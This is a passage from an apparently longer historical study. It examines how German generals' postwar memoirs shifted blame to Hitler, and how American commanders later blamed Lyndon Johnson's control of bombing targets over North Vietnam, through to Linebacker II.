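The questionnaire came from the US Army's historical branch, later the Historical Division, which wanted the German side of the battles for its official history. From 1946 it asked captured officers to write whole studies. *Holding down the Fort?* (Krug 2009) counts more than 2,500 of them by 1961. *Anhang*, the appendix to Esther-Julia Howell's book on the programme, gives a later count of 2,076. At first the Americans asked only about fighting against US troops, but in late 1946, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, they added the Eastern Front.

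The Germans largely supervised themselves. Panels of senior German officers read each manuscript before the Americans did and could demand changes. In March 1947 Field Marshal Georg von Küchler told the prisoners writing about the Russian campaign at Garmisch that they were writing German history and building a monument to their troops. He told them not to incriminate superiors, comrades or subordinates, and to use names only if the Americans already knew them. Küchler had crimes of his own to hide. The German historian Johannes Hürter has traced his part in the murder of several hundred psychiatric patients near Leningrad in 1941, and in 1948 an American court sentenced him to twenty years for war crimes.

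Halder joined the programme in the autumn of 1946 and took charge of the German writers the next year. From 1948 he headed its Control Group, which planned the studies and chose who wrote them. Howell calls him a gatekeeper in the conclusion of her book. The American officers were mostly young and had never held large commands, so they could hardly judge what famous generals told them. They ended up fetching files, maps and typists. The generals could consult the captured army records, but civilian historians could not use them until the late 1950s, so for about a decade few outsiders could check the generals' work.

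In 1947 the programme's permanent writers could expect 400 to 700 Reichsmarks a month, a daily hot meal and housing for their families. The programme also offered protection. Halder and Guderian were both on Allied lists of suspected war criminals, and *Die kriegsgeschichtliche Kooperation im Spannungsfeld des Kalten Krieges*, another chapter of Howell's book, describes how the Historical Division tried to keep such men away from the prosecutors at Nuremberg. In February 1946 the division's chief in Europe asked to question suspects before the prosecutors did, but the chief prosecutor refused. The division promised Walter Warlimont, Jodl's deputy, that it would lock up his reports until after his trial. He still went to prison, where he kept writing for the Americans.

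The prosecutors did not charge Halder, since he had spent the last months of the war in Hitler's concentration camps. A German denazification court cleared him completely in October 1948. Bavarian officials appealed, then dropped the case in September 1950, three months into the Korean War. In 1961 the American government gave him a medal for his civilian service.

### Liddell Hart and the memoirs

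Basil Liddell Hart, a British military writer, also interviewed captured generals and published the results in 1948 as *The Other Side of the Hill* (*The German Generals Talk* in America). According to Time's review, most of the generals had read his work and talked well, "and with the wisdom of hindsight". Liddell Hart needed their good opinion because he had been Britain's best-known advocate of defensive warfare, and the success of German tanks in 1940 had badly damaged his reputation.

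Liddell Hart badgered the defeated generals to acknowledge his influence, according to The Spectator's 1989 review of John Mearsheimer's book about him. The English edition of Guderian's memoirs, *Panzer Leader* (1952), contains a paragraph crediting Liddell Hart with ideas behind the German tank forces. Guderian added it at Liddell Hart's request, and it does not appear in the 1951 German edition. Liddell Hart, who also wrote the foreword, presented the generals to English readers as thoughtful professionals, and they in turn praised his foresight.

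In his 1949 pamphlet *Hitler as War Lord*, Halder concluded that Hitler had been no commander in the German sense of the word. This conclusion suited Halder, who as chief of staff had helped to plan Hitler's campaigns until September 1942. In his memoirs, Guderian presented himself as the creator of Germany's tank arm and one of the few men who argued with Hitler to his face. He did argue with Hitler, but historians have since complained that he took credit for other officers' work on tanks.

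Manstein's *Lost Victories* (1955) makes the most careful case against Hitler. In the passage printed in *Erich von Manstein Explains the German Defeat (Retrospective Account, 1955)*, Manstein grants that Hitler had an active mind but says he lacked "a real training in strategy and grand tactics". As a result, Manstein argues, Hitler chased several objectives at once and never understood that an army must be strong at the decisive point, even if that means taking risks elsewhere. The book's title implies that a trained commander could have won.

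Manstein had war crimes to answer for as well as a reputation to defend. In 1941 he had signed an order calling for the ruthless treatment of partisans and Jews (The Washington Times, 2011, reviewing a biography). A British court in Hamburg convicted him in 1949 on nine of seventeen charges and sentenced him to eighteen years, of which he served about four. Churchill spoke in Parliament against the trial, and a Labour MP defended Manstein without pay. On how far the British public shared their view, Cowling (2017) cites another historian's finding that organised opposition never came close to a mass movement. In *Lost Victories* Manstein wrote about the war almost entirely as a problem of moving armies. He did not mention that he had sent soldiers to help the SS kill some 11,000 Jews at Simferopol.

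By then the Western allies wanted a West German army, and only former officers of Hitler's army knew how to build one. In October 1950 a group of them met secretly at Himmerod Abbey and drew up a plan for Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. They needed the public to believe that Hitler's army had behaved decently, because few people would have trusted the old officers otherwise. *Wehrmacht Generals, West German Society, and the Debate on Rearmament 1949-1959* (Westermann, 2004), a review of Alaric Searle's book, sums up Searle's thesis with the joke that rearmament was too important to leave to the politicians. Three members of Halder's Control Group joined the new army in 1956, and Manstein advised the government on it. Halder despised the plans for politically educated citizen soldiers, and in 1955 he called the new army a monstrosity.

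### What the wartime records show

Geoffrey Megargee argued in *Inside Hitler's High Command* (2000) that Hitler's senior advisers were as short-sighted about strategy as he was and share the blame for the war and its results. Megargee used papers the advisers had written at the time.

The generals later said that Hitler had dragged them into an impossible war in Russia. In *Rejecting Catastrophe*, Megargee shows from their plans that in 1941 they expected to win it in eleven to fourteen weeks, including a three-week pause to resupply. They thought the Red Army had two million men, when it had more than five million. On 23 July Halder predicted that the army would be in Leningrad and Moscow within a month, on the Volga in early October, and in the oil ports of the Caucasus a month after that. Officers who served one dictatorship had little reason to think that another would collapse at the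 first blow, so Megargee can explain their confidence only by their racism and their earlier easy victories.

They paid just as little attention to supply and intelligence. Their objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres from the start line, over bad roads and railways of a different gauge. The number of working vehicles fell by 25 to 30 per cent in the first month. German intelligence had found no sign of large Soviet reserves, but by 1 August the Soviets had formed 144 new divisions. In early December, just before the Red Army attacked, the same service reported that the Soviets were too exhausted to do so.

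Halder was more reckless than Hitler that November. On 7 November Hitler admitted to Brauchitsch that Germany could not reach the Volga or the Caucasus oilfields that year. The same day Halder sent the armies a map of his goals for them before winter. His minimum line ran at least 250 kilometres east of Moscow, and the line he wanted also took in Stalingrad and the oil of Maykop. When he met the armies' chiefs of staff at Orsha on the 13th, they objected, and two of the three army groups wanted to stop and dig in. Halder gave up the distant goals but insisted on the attack on Moscow. When a supply officer warned him that the army group could not sustain it, Halder agreed that the officer's figures were worrying but said that war took "a little luck, too".

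This is hard to reconcile with the picture of a prudent General Staff restraining a gambler, and so is a letter that Eduard Wagner, the army's chief supply officer, wrote on 5 October, after the victory at Kiev. "I am constantly astounded at the Führer's military judgment," he wrote, and he credited Hitler with the success in the south. After the war, the generals used Hitler's decision to turn south as one of their main examples of his meddling. Stahel doubts that taking Moscow would have won the war, which weakens their complaint further.

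The memoirs are least reliable on the criminal orders. On 30 March 1941 Hitler told the senior commanders that the war in Russia would be one of extermination, with Soviet political officers and intellectuals as targets. Megargee finds no hint in any source from the time that the commanders resisted. Three days earlier Brauchitsch had already told them that their troops must see the war as a struggle between races and act "with the necessary harshness". Megargee relies on Hürter's *Hitlers Heerführer* (2007), a study of the generals who led the armies and army groups in Russia, for the commanders' attitudes. In the autumn of 1941 these generals' headquarters issued further orders of the same kind on their own authority.

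In *The Myth of the Eastern Front* (2008), Ronald Smelser and Edward Davies trace the generals' story into popular culture. They write that the generals "conjured up a black-and-white world" in which Hitler represented evil and the generals virtue (quoted in Readly's *The Stalingrad myths*, 2023).

### What the memoirs got right

Smelser and Davies, quoted in Long's *The Value of Hitler's Brilliant Generals*, say that Manstein and Guderian mixed half-truths, lies and omissions with truth. According to HistoryNet, Manstein's *Lost Victories* is as good a source as any on how divisions and armies moved, but it should carry a warning label.

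Documents from the time confirm several of the generals' complaints, including those about the halt order, the Stalingrad airlift and the divided offensive of July 1942, which Halder opposed. Megargee argues that Hitler's interference became less useful after the first winter, but was "never quite so absolute nor so counterproductive as his generals claimed".

Some corrections go too far. Barnes & Noble's summary of Megargee's *Inside Hitler's High Command* describes the generals' strategic ideas as no better than Hitler's "and often worse". That is fair of Halder in November 1941 but not in July 1942, and the generals' bad judgement in 1941 does not show that Hitler commanded well in 1942. The Australian War Memorial writes that most senior officers greeted the order to stand firm before Moscow with relief. A few did, but Bock, Hoepner, Guderian and Strauss all wanted to withdraw.

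Even Halder's diary, the best wartime source, has problems. Megargee warns that Halder edited it heavily after the war, and Readly calls it extensively rewritten. An American transcriber also spent weeks going through it with him in 1947. But Halder kept the entry of 3 July 1941 in which he declared the campaign won, even though removing it would have helped his reputation. Entries like this one are therefore probably safer to use than those in which he foresees disaster.

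### The advisers who survived

The generals had few people left to contradict them. Hitler was dead, and nobody respectable wanted to defend him. Many of the officers who had supported his decisions were dead too. The Allies hanged Keitel and Jodl in October 1946, Göring killed himself the night before, and Jeschonnek, who had first told Hitler that an airlift to Stalingrad was possible, had shot himself in 1943. *Manstein*, a book review from the Australian Army's The Cove, observes that anyone who could have checked Manstein's story was "dead, discredited or prudently mute" by the time *Lost Victories* came out in English.

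An adviser who was overruled also has an advantage over one whose advice the leader took. Halder never had to explain a failed attack on Moscow in September 1941, because Hitler did not let him try one. Everyone could see what had gone wrong with Hitler's choices, and the generals could compare those choices with an imagined campaign in which the trucks kept running and the Soviets did what the staff expected.

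Hindsight also changed what the generals remembered. Reviewing a book of essays by former generals, The Spectator (1956) remarked that it was harder to sympathise with them for blaming everything on Hitler if so many had known so early that he was mad. The reviewer, writing before the army's files were open, shrewdly guessed that they probably had not seen things so clearly at the time.

Memoirs from other countries show the same bias. Zhukov wrote about Stalin after Stalin's death, and American commanders wrote about civilian control of the bombing of North Vietnam after Johnson had left office discredited by the war. Churchill is the exception among the leaders accused of overreach, because he survived, won and published first. Brooke then had to answer him, so historians have both sides of their quarrels.

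### The effect on Western armies

The German studies reached American officers. The US Army began printing them as official pamphlets in 1951, put them on reading lists at its schools, and invited former German officers to lecture. In 1952 it asked Halder's group to comment on its main operations manual, and it adopted several of the group's suggestions in the 1954 edition. The historian Kevin Soutor thinks the studies greatly influenced American plans for defending Europe against a larger Soviet army. Robert Hutchinson (2014), as quoted in the online discussion *Historische Rolle von Halder und seine Bewertung*, also considers the Germans very important to the army's planners, at least until nuclear weapons made German methods seem out of date. Krug is more cautious, because similar wording in a manual does not prove where an idea came from, and the army never reorganised its forces to match.

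This evidence is mostly about tactics, but it carried a political lesson. The Germans recommended a mobile defence, in which commanders give up ground and then counter-attack. This works only if nobody above them forbids a retreat, and Hitler was the standard example of a leader who did. In West Germany, however, the ground that generals might have given up was full of the citizens of an allied country, so politicians had an obvious interest in which ground the army held.

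Howell finds that the American officers in the programme, like the Germans, thought of themselves as apolitical men who followed orders, which made them receptive to the Germans' account. In 1957 Huntington wrote in *The Soldier and the State* that the German generals had tried to behave like professional soldiers and did well by that standard. He therefore based his model of a professional officer partly on these men, and historians who later gained access to their files learned how far they had shared Hitler's aims. In 1994 Peter Tsouras, a retired American lieutenant colonel, republished three of the German studies. According to Howell, he wrote in his introduction that Hitler's unqualified interference had doomed the army, and did not mention the army's crimes. The Cove reports that junior armour officers still flock to *Lost Victories*.

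The memoirs probably made it easier to believe that politicians should stay out of operations, because they supplied a famous example in which the interfering politician was Hitler, whom hardly anyone wanted to defend. None of this shows that the memoirs created the belief. American officers had their own reasons for it, including MacArthur's dismissal in 1951, and Huntington based his theory on much more than the German case.

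## Johnson and the choice of bombing targets, 1965–68

In the 1960s American officers began to make the same complaint about President Lyndon Johnson that German generals had made about Hitler. From March 1965 to October 1968 the United States bombed North Vietnam in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, and Johnson decided which bridges, railway yards and power stations its aircraft could attack. The campaign failed, and his commanders blamed the restrictions.

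Communist North Vietnam, governed from Hanoi, was sending soldiers and weapons to help the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas in South Vietnam, overthrow the American-backed government there. Parks's *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War* lists three aims for the bombing: to reduce this flow and make it more costly, to raise South Vietnamese morale, and to punish Hanoi for as long as it kept fighting. Johnson also feared a war with China or the Soviet Union, and he did not want to lose his domestic reforms or his support abroad. Clodfelter's *Air Power and Limited War* (1987) attributes the political limits on the bombing to these concerns.

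### The 94-target list

In 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the four American armed services and a chairman, had their planners choose bombing targets in North Vietnam. The planners considered 451 possible targets, picked 99 in May and cut the list to 94 by 24 August. Only eight of the original 99 were factories, power plants or radio stations, and these had the lowest priority. Most of the others were airfields, barracks, headquarters, supply dumps, ports and bridges. Kamps (2001) printed the list in *The JCS 94-Target List* to show that several historians, including Clodfelter, were wrong to describe it as a plan to wreck North Vietnam's industry, much as the Allies had bombed Germany's.

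Kamps is right about the list, but the Joint Chiefs' ideas changed. Clodfelter shows that in November 1966 they proposed attacking eight major power plants, partly to disrupt daily life in Hanoi and the port of Haiphong.

In 1965 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to attack all the targets on their list in about twelve weeks. Aircraft would cut the roads and railways in the south of North Vietnam, then the links with China, then mine Haiphong and destroy the supply dumps, and finally bomb industry outside the towns. The Defense Department's chief lawyer found the list consistent with the law of war. But Johnson and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, rejected the list and the timetable and chose to increase the pressure slowly. The first raid, on 2 March 1965, hit an ammunition depot and a small naval base in the far south, and almost two weeks passed before the next. Admiral Ulysses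 S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said that the North Vietnamese "probably didn't even know the planes were there".

### How Phuc Yen became a target

Phuc Yen airfield, near Hanoi, was sixth on the list. At the end of 1964 all 34 of North Vietnam's fighters were there.

A proposal to bomb a target had to pass through several offices. The air force planned its raids from a headquarters near Saigon, and the navy from aircraft carriers. Both answered, through separate commands, to Sharp in Hawaii, according to Berg's *Control, Coordinate, or Deconflict?*. Sharp sent his requests to General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who took them to McNamara. McNamara's civilian staff managed the campaign, and the State Department watched for diplomatic trouble. Johnson made the final decision, often at his Tuesday lunch.

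On 23 August 1967 Sharp again asked to attack Phuc Yen, because MiG fighters were interfering with his bombers. Wheeler supported him. McNamara objected that the United States would lose more aircraft in the raids than it destroyed, and that Sharp would have to keep repeating them. Sharp replied that a surprise attack could catch many of the MiGs on the ground. Both officers asked again in September, and after more air battles on the 25th Johnson approved two raids for the 28th. He then cancelled them because the Romanian prime minister was visiting Hanoi and the State Department hoped he might help to arrange peace talks.

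Wheeler asked again on 4 October, without success. That week Johnson remarked that an attack would kill 200 Soviet technicians, according to Clodfelter. He finally gave permission on 23 October. The next day American pilots flew 64 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) against the field, followed by smaller raids over the next two days. The attacks destroyed three MiGs, damaged three more and put the runway out of use, according to the Chiefs' official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the War in Vietnam, 1960–1968* (Cosmas, 2009).

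More than three years had passed since the Chiefs first listed the airfield. The delay left American aircraft exposed to MiGs, which forced 56 of them to drop their bombs early in September alone. Johnson waited for political reasons, which Sharp was in no position to weigh. McNamara's objection, however, was a military estimate that Sharp's commanders were better qualified to make, although the raids caught fewer aircraft than Sharp had hoped.

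Approvals usually came with conditions. General Joseph Moore, who commanded the air force's part of the campaign at the start, recalled that his orders fixed the number of aircraft, the number of bombs on each and the time over the target. If bad weather made him miss that time, he had to cancel the raid and seek approval again. Later conditions varied by target. In October 1967 pilots could bomb Hanoi's power station only once, and only with a guided bomb. They could attack the small port of Cam Pha only when every ship was at least 2,000 yards from the docks. For a time Johnson also banned flights through a ten-mile circle around Hanoi, which limited pilots' routes.

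The rule about ships had an obvious political purpose, because many of them were Soviet. Setting bomb loads and arrival times from Washington was overreach, since nobody there could see the weather. Parks notes that the White House also approved targets a week at a time at first, which made it easier for the North Vietnamese to guess the bombers' routes and place missiles along them.

### The Tuesday lunch

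Johnson began the lunches in February 1964, according to *Chairmen in Crisis* (Poole and Andrade, 2013). His regular guests were McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, and the national security adviser, first McGeorge Bundy and later Walt Rostow. A note held by the National Security Archive (1967) describes a meeting of about two hours, sometimes twice a week, that settled a good share of American foreign policy.

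Sharp later complained that no professional military man, not even Wheeler, attended the lunches until late 1967. That is slightly too strong, because Cosmas finds that Wheeler came occasionally before he became a regular guest in October of that year. It is hard to say exactly how often he came, because the fullest notes, by the press aide Tom Johnson, date mostly from July 1967 onwards (LBJ Library, 2025). Tom Johnson's folder *September 26, 1967* covers a lunch two days before the cancelled raid on Phuc Yen. It lists McNamara, a senior State Department official, the head of the CIA, Rostow and the press secretary, but no officer. So for about 31 of Rolling Thunder's 44 months, the men who chose the targets usually did so without a military officer present.

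Johnson supposedly boasted about his control over bombing targets. *Rolling Thunder* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) quotes him as saying that he would not let the generals "bomb the smallest outhouse" without checking with him. *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012), in the same magazine, gives the line as "They can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval." Neither article dates the remark, and the wording may be someone's recollection.

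Whatever Johnson said, pilots chose their own targets on most bombing sorties. By Parks's count, American aircraft flew about 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, and only about 1,000 of them were against fixed targets that the White House had approved. The great majority were armed reconnaissance, in which pilots patrolled roads and railways in areas set by Washington and attacked the trucks, trains and boats they found.

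Johnson also said that he spent ten hours a day worrying about the war and "picking the targets one by one". This is closer to the truth for fixed targets, but he picked them from lists that officers had already shortened. In July 1967 Sharp proposed 24 targets near the Chinese border, and Wheeler tentatively kept 13. Sharp then sent a longer list, the Chiefs' staff cut it to ten, and Johnson approved all ten on 9 August. The same day he overrode the Joint Chiefs by authorising attacks on the minor ports of Cam Pha and Hon Gai, which they had advised leaving alone until North Vietnam began using them in place of Haiphong.

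Most of the decisions Johnson originated were vetoes, bans on bombing certain areas, and pauses. He stopped the bombing campaign completely eight times between March 1965 and March 1968. Thompson (2000), in *To Hanoi and Back*, an official air force history, says no earlier president had involved himself so deeply in the details of targets and tactics.

### The closed zones and the fear of China

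Aircraft needed specific permission from the White House to bomb a fixed target within 30 miles of Hanoi or 10 miles of Haiphong. In December 1966, Johnson added prohibited areas inside these restricted areas, usually extending 10 miles from the centre of Hanoi and 4 miles from the centre of Haiphong. He gave permission to bomb there less often. A buffer zone along the Chinese border was 25 to 30 miles deep.

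Johnson had the Korean War in mind. In 1950 General MacArthur had assured Truman that China was unlikely to enter it, and within weeks Chinese armies were driving the Americans south. When Wheeler told Johnson in June 1966 that mining Haiphong would not bring in China or the Soviet Union, Johnson asked, "Are you more sure than MacArthur was?"

Cosmas writes that China had already sent tens of thousands of anti-aircraft troops and engineers to North Vietnam, and concludes that Johnson had reason for concern. The historian Chen Jian, using Chinese sources, put the total at about 320,000 over the whole period, with as many as 170,000 there at one time in 1967. On 21 August 1967 Chinese fighters shot down two American aircraft that had strayed across the border. China did not increase its help to Hanoi after this, so the risk from any single incident may have been smaller than Johnson feared.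 But he could not have known that in 1965, and an invasion or an all-out attack would have been a much greater provocation than a navigation error.

The Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam's anti-aircraft missiles and some of the crews. When American aircraft found the first missile site in April 1965, Washington refused permission to bomb it. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, thought that leaving the sites alone would signal to North Vietnam not to fire the missiles, and he told Moore that they were only a political gesture. On 24 July a Soviet crew shot down an American fighter. Killing Soviet soldiers was politically dangerous, and Johnson could reasonably have accepted some extra losses to avoid it. But McNaughton was predicting whether an enemy would fire newly installed missiles, and he had no good reason to trust his own judgement over the air commanders'.

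Secrecy made the restrictions less effective. In August 1967 Johnson suspended attacks near Hanoi from the 24th to help two French intermediaries who were carrying a peace offer there. Nobody told Sharp the reason. Bad weather had left him with a backlog of targets, and he asked to hit several new ones as well, so that Hanoi would not think the United States was wavering. Johnson refused the new targets but let him attack the old ones when the sky cleared. After three days of heavy raids, North Vietnam cancelled the visit.

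### The Stennis hearings

Johnson relaxed the limits in 1967. In the spring, American aircraft attacked the Thai Nguyen steelworks, the power stations in Hanoi and Haiphong, and two MiG bases for the first time. He then closed the area around Hanoi to bombing again. Senator John Stennis, who sympathised with the air commanders, announced hearings before his subcommittee on military preparedness. They opened on 9 August, and that day Johnson approved 16 more targets.

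The subcommittee heard ten officers, one of them retired, and McNamara. Its report, the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), gives the state of the target list on 25 August:

| Fixed targets in North Vietnam | Number |
|---|---|
| On the combined list | 427 |
| Recommended by the Joint Chiefs | 359 |
| Authorised | 302 |
| Recommended but not authorised | 57 |

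McNamara used these figures to argue that he and the Chiefs disagreed about very little. He said most of the 57 targets were minor and not worth a pilot's life, and that bombing others risked a confrontation with China or the Soviet Union. Wheeler told the senators all 57 were worthwhile.

By then the president had approved 84 per cent of what the Chiefs recommended, but many of the approvals had come late. In 1966 American aircraft struck only 22 of the 242 targets then on the Chiefs' list. On 9 August 1967 the Chiefs were still waiting for permission to attack 70 targets. McNamara privately told a former Secretary of State that his testimony was "the truth, but not the whole truth", because he was trying to hold off a much wider war.

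The senators sided with the officers on every disputed point. They blamed civilians for "gradualism" and called for closing Haiphong and bombing every significant military target. Their one-sided finding changed Johnson's behaviour. He began to lose confidence in McNamara, gave Wheeler a regular place at lunch, and in late October and early November approved some of the most important targets of the war. Between 23 October and 20 November the United States lost 48 aircraft over North Vietnam.

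Sharp reported at the end of March 1968 that his aircraft had struck 331 of the 372 targets then authorised. Over the whole campaign, fighters flew 304,000 sorties and B-52 heavy bombers flew 2,380. Estimates of the bombs dropped range from roughly 640,000 to 860,000 tons, and the United States lost more than 900 aircraft.

### Gradual escalation

Parks and Kamps blame the slow start. It gave North Vietnam time to organise more than 500,000 civilians to repair roads and move supplies, to scatter its stores, and to import 2,000 generators before the bombing reached its power stations. Kamps counts 1,400 anti-aircraft guns and no missile sites in September 1964, against 7,500 guns and 200 missile sites in October 1968. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives a lower figure of 5,795 guns for 1968, which is still more than four times Kamps's 1964 count.

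Kamps also quotes Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese staff officer, who said that if all the bombing had come at once "it would have hurt our efforts", whereas slow escalation left plenty of time to prepare. But Bui Tin did not say that faster bombing would have won the war. When the interviewer asked how the Americans could have won, he answered that they should have sent troops into Laos to cut the Ho Chi Minh trail, the supply route to the south.

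The argument is therefore strongest on aircraft losses. A twelve-week attack in the spring of 1965 would have met far weaker defences, and the United States would probably have lost fewer aircraft in doing the same damage. It is unclear whether that damage would have made Hanoi stop. Cosmas, writing for the Joint Chiefs' history office, thinks the Chiefs' plan would no doubt have produced different results, but that the size of the difference and the risk of a wider war "remain matters of conjecture".

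### The supplies Hanoi needed

Clodfelter gives several causes for the failure, including Johnson's restrictions, the monsoon and the military's own management, but he puts equal weight on the kind of war the communists were fighting. Guerrillas who choose when to fight use little ammunition and almost no fuel. In December 1965 the CIA estimated that the communist forces in the south needed an average of 12 tons of supplies a day from outside. McNaughton's figure the next month was 80 tons, rising to 140 as more troops arrived. North Vietnam was importing about 5,800 tons a day in 1967, so even 140 tons was between 2 and 3 per cent of its imports.

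The political scientist Robert Pape made a similar argument in *Bombing to Win* (1996). Both he and Clodfelter contrast these years with 1972, when American bombers faced a conventional invasion that needed far more fuel and shells. Kamps objects that the war was already becoming conventional. A North Vietnamese regiment had reached the south by December 1964, and by early 1966 as many as twelve battalions were arriving each month. This is a fair correction, but regular troops can also get by on few supplies if they avoid long battles, and McNamara's analysts found that the communists usually could.

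The attack on North Vietnam's oil tested the military's theory fairly directly. The Joint Chiefs said in November 1965 that oil was the most important target system, and Sharp predicted that destroying the oil stores, together with mining and heavier attacks on transport, would bring Hanoi to negotiate or make the insurgency wither. Johnson hesitated for months. When he agreed, he insisted on hand-picked crews and good weather, and ruled out one date because it was a Sunday.

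The raids began on 29 June 1966 and destroyed most of the storage at Hanoi and Haiphong. At the end of July North Vietnam could still store about 75,000 tons of oil, and its war effort needed about 32,000 tons a year. The delay had made it easier to disperse fuel in drums, which North Vietnam had done. Sharp had also wanted mining, which he did not get, so the raids were not a complete test of his plan. Still, military intelligence had reported the same annual need seven months before the raids, when the country could store 179,000 tons. The Chiefs could have seen that they would have to destroy nearly all of that storage.

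That summer 47 scientists, known as the Jason group, studied the bombing for McNamara. They concluded that the trucks carrying supplies south needed only about 5 per cent of North Vietnam's oil, and that a farming country was a poor target for air attack. McNamara never again recommended heavier bombing. A second Jason study, in December 1967, found that the campaign had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the fighting in the south. According to Clodfelter, it also found that repairs and new routes had made the transport system harder to cut.

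An air force study came to the opposite conclusion, estimating that without the bombing the communists could have had 600,000 men in the south by mid-1967. Cosmas points out that the conclusions of the wartime studies tended to match the views of whoever had ordered them, and that the Jason scientists never examined what would happen if the United States closed every import route at once. Partial evidence from Haiphong suggests that closing every route would have been difficult. By late September 1967, raids on the roads and bridges around the port had cut the cargo that could move inland from 9,700 tons a day to 4,300, still far more than the forces in the south required.

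The bombing did strain North Vietnam, and McNamara himself told the Senate that the country had put 500,000 people to work on repairs. But on 30 January 1968 some 70,000 communist troops attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet Offensive. Air commanders had said for years that Rolling Thunder was preventing an offensive on that scale.

### What the Joint Chiefs told Johnson

The Chiefs were divided at the start. In April 1964 General Curtis LeMay of the air force and General Wallace Greene of the Marines wanted to expand the war immediately. General Maxwell Taylor, then the chairman, disagreed, and so did the head of the navy and Wheeler, who was still head of the army. McNamara let the matter drop. Taylor saw his job as winning the Chiefs' support for the president's policy, and Poole and Andrade report that some of the Chiefs did not trust him.

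Wheeler succeeded him that summer and worked to get the Chiefs to agree, but this made little difference. After a White House meeting in December 1964, he told them wryly that nobody had disagreed with their paper "except to the course of action recommended".

H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, called the Chiefs "five silent men" in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). He argued that they went along with a policy they expected to fail and did not confront the president. According to Cosmas, Johnson kept them quiet by giving them part of what they asked for each time, but never all of it, so they went on believing that loyalty would eventually get them the rest. Unlike Alanbrooke and his colleagues, who could make Churchill worry that they would resign, Johnson's Chiefs gave him little reason to worry.

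In the later years the Chiefs pressed for more targets almost every month and contradicted McNamara in front of the Senate, so "silent" is too strong a word for them. They were less frank about their own failings. No single commander ran Rolling Thunder, because the air force and navy kept separate chains of command under Sharp. In November 1965 the two services also divided North Vietnam into zones, mainly to share out armed reconnaissance. General William Momyer, who led the air force's part of the campaign from 1966, later called the zones fundamentally wrong, but in 1967 Sharp told the Senate that the command arrangements were "working beautifully". Berg suggests that the officers may have played down such problems to present a united front against McNamara.

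Johnson could question his officers well when he met them. At the June 1966 meeting on the oil raids, he asked Wheeler what would result if all his hopes came true. Wheeler said that within 60 to 90 days the raids would start to affect the whole flow of men and supplies, and that this was a war of attrition. Johnson then asked whether Wheeler had any doubt that the attack was in the national interest, and Wheeler said he had none. The CIA's estimate of 12 tons a day was six months old by then, but neither man mentioned it in the exchange that Clodfelter prints.

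## Linebacker II and the claim that the military's hands were tied, 1972–91

In Operation Linebacker II, President Richard Nixon, who succeeded Johnson in January 1969, bombed Hanoi and Haiphong with B-52s for eleven days in December 1972. North Vietnam returned to peace talks in early January and signed an agreement on the 27th. Many American commanders concluded that Johnson could have had the same result in 1965 if he had let them bomb as they wished. Linebacker II thus became the main evidence for the hands-tied thesis, the claim that the United States lost in Vietnam because civilians kept the military from using its full force.

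### Eleven days in December

In October 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, and Le Duc Tho, Hanoi's chief negotiator, settled on a draft peace agreement. It allowed North Vietnamese troops to stay in South Vietnam, whose president, Nguyen Van Thieu, rejected it. He had first learned of the draft from captured enemy documents. When the talks resumed on 20 November, Kissinger presented 69 changes that Thieu wanted, and Tho replied with changes of his own. The talks broke down on 13 December. The next day Nixon ordered a three-day attack on Hanoi, which he extended indefinitely after it began.

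Nixon had two aims, according to Clodfelter. He wanted to break Hanoi's will to hold out before the new Congress met on 3 January, because he expected Congress to cut off money for the war. He also wanted to show Thieu that the United States would defend South Vietnam if Hanoi broke the agreement.

The air force had gathered 206 B-52s on Guam and in Thailand, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *B-52s and Linebacker II*. Air Force Global Strike Command says the bombers flew 729 sorties and dropped 15,237 tons of bombs, mostly on railway yards and storage areas. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1972* lists 26 American aircraft lost, including 15 B-52s. The mayor of Hanoi reported just over 1,300 civilians killed, and Haiphong reported 305. Clodfelter attributes the fairly low toll to careful targeting and to the evacuation of Hanoi, which had begun two weeks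 before the raids.

The historian Stephen Ambrose, writing for HistoryNet, says that Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the Secretary of Defense advised Nixon against sending B-52s over Hanoi because North Vietnam's missiles could reach the bombers. If so, Nixon overrode his most senior officer to launch the campaign that officers later cited as evidence against civilian interference. But the Joint Chiefs had prepared plans for such raids, and Moorer soon changed his mind. In 1973 he said that air power had finally had "its day in court".

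### Sharp, LeMay and Summers

Admiral Sharp, Johnson's commander in the Pacific, wrote *Strategy for Defeat* (1978), the fullest case that the military's hands had been tied. "Our air power did not fail us," he wrote; "it was the decision makers." Sharp accepted that civilians should control the armed forces, but he thought that once civilians had decided to fight, they should mostly follow professional advice on how to do it. General LeMay put it more bluntly, telling an interviewer in 1986 that the United States could have won "in any two-week period you want to mention."

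General William Westmoreland, who commanded US troops in South Vietnam until 1968, said that negotiations began to move when Nixon used the available force in a way that truly hurt the North. Clodfelter reports that many air commanders compared Linebacker II with the Joint Chiefs' 94-target plan of 1964 and believed that such an attack in the spring of 1965 would have won the war. Alexander Haig, Kissinger's military assistant, was "absolutely, categorically convinced" that Nixon could have ended the war by doing in 1969 what he did in 1972, according to *Nixon's War* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the war. *Operation Linebacker II* (2025) acknowledges that both sides immediately violated the peace agreement but still holds that the bombing "led directly" to it.

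Harry Summers, an army colonel, made a different criticism in *On Strategy* (1982). He argued that the United States had worn itself out fighting the guerrillas in the South, a secondary enemy, when it should have concentrated on stopping North Vietnam. He blamed a failure to connect military strategy with national policy. Soldiers shared in that failure, and removing Johnson's limits on bombing would not have corrected it. Clodfelter objects that Summers leaves out how many Viet Cong there were before 1968. They made up most of the enemy's soldiers then, and if the army had ignored them, there might have been no South Vietnam left to defend.

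### The October draft and the January agreement

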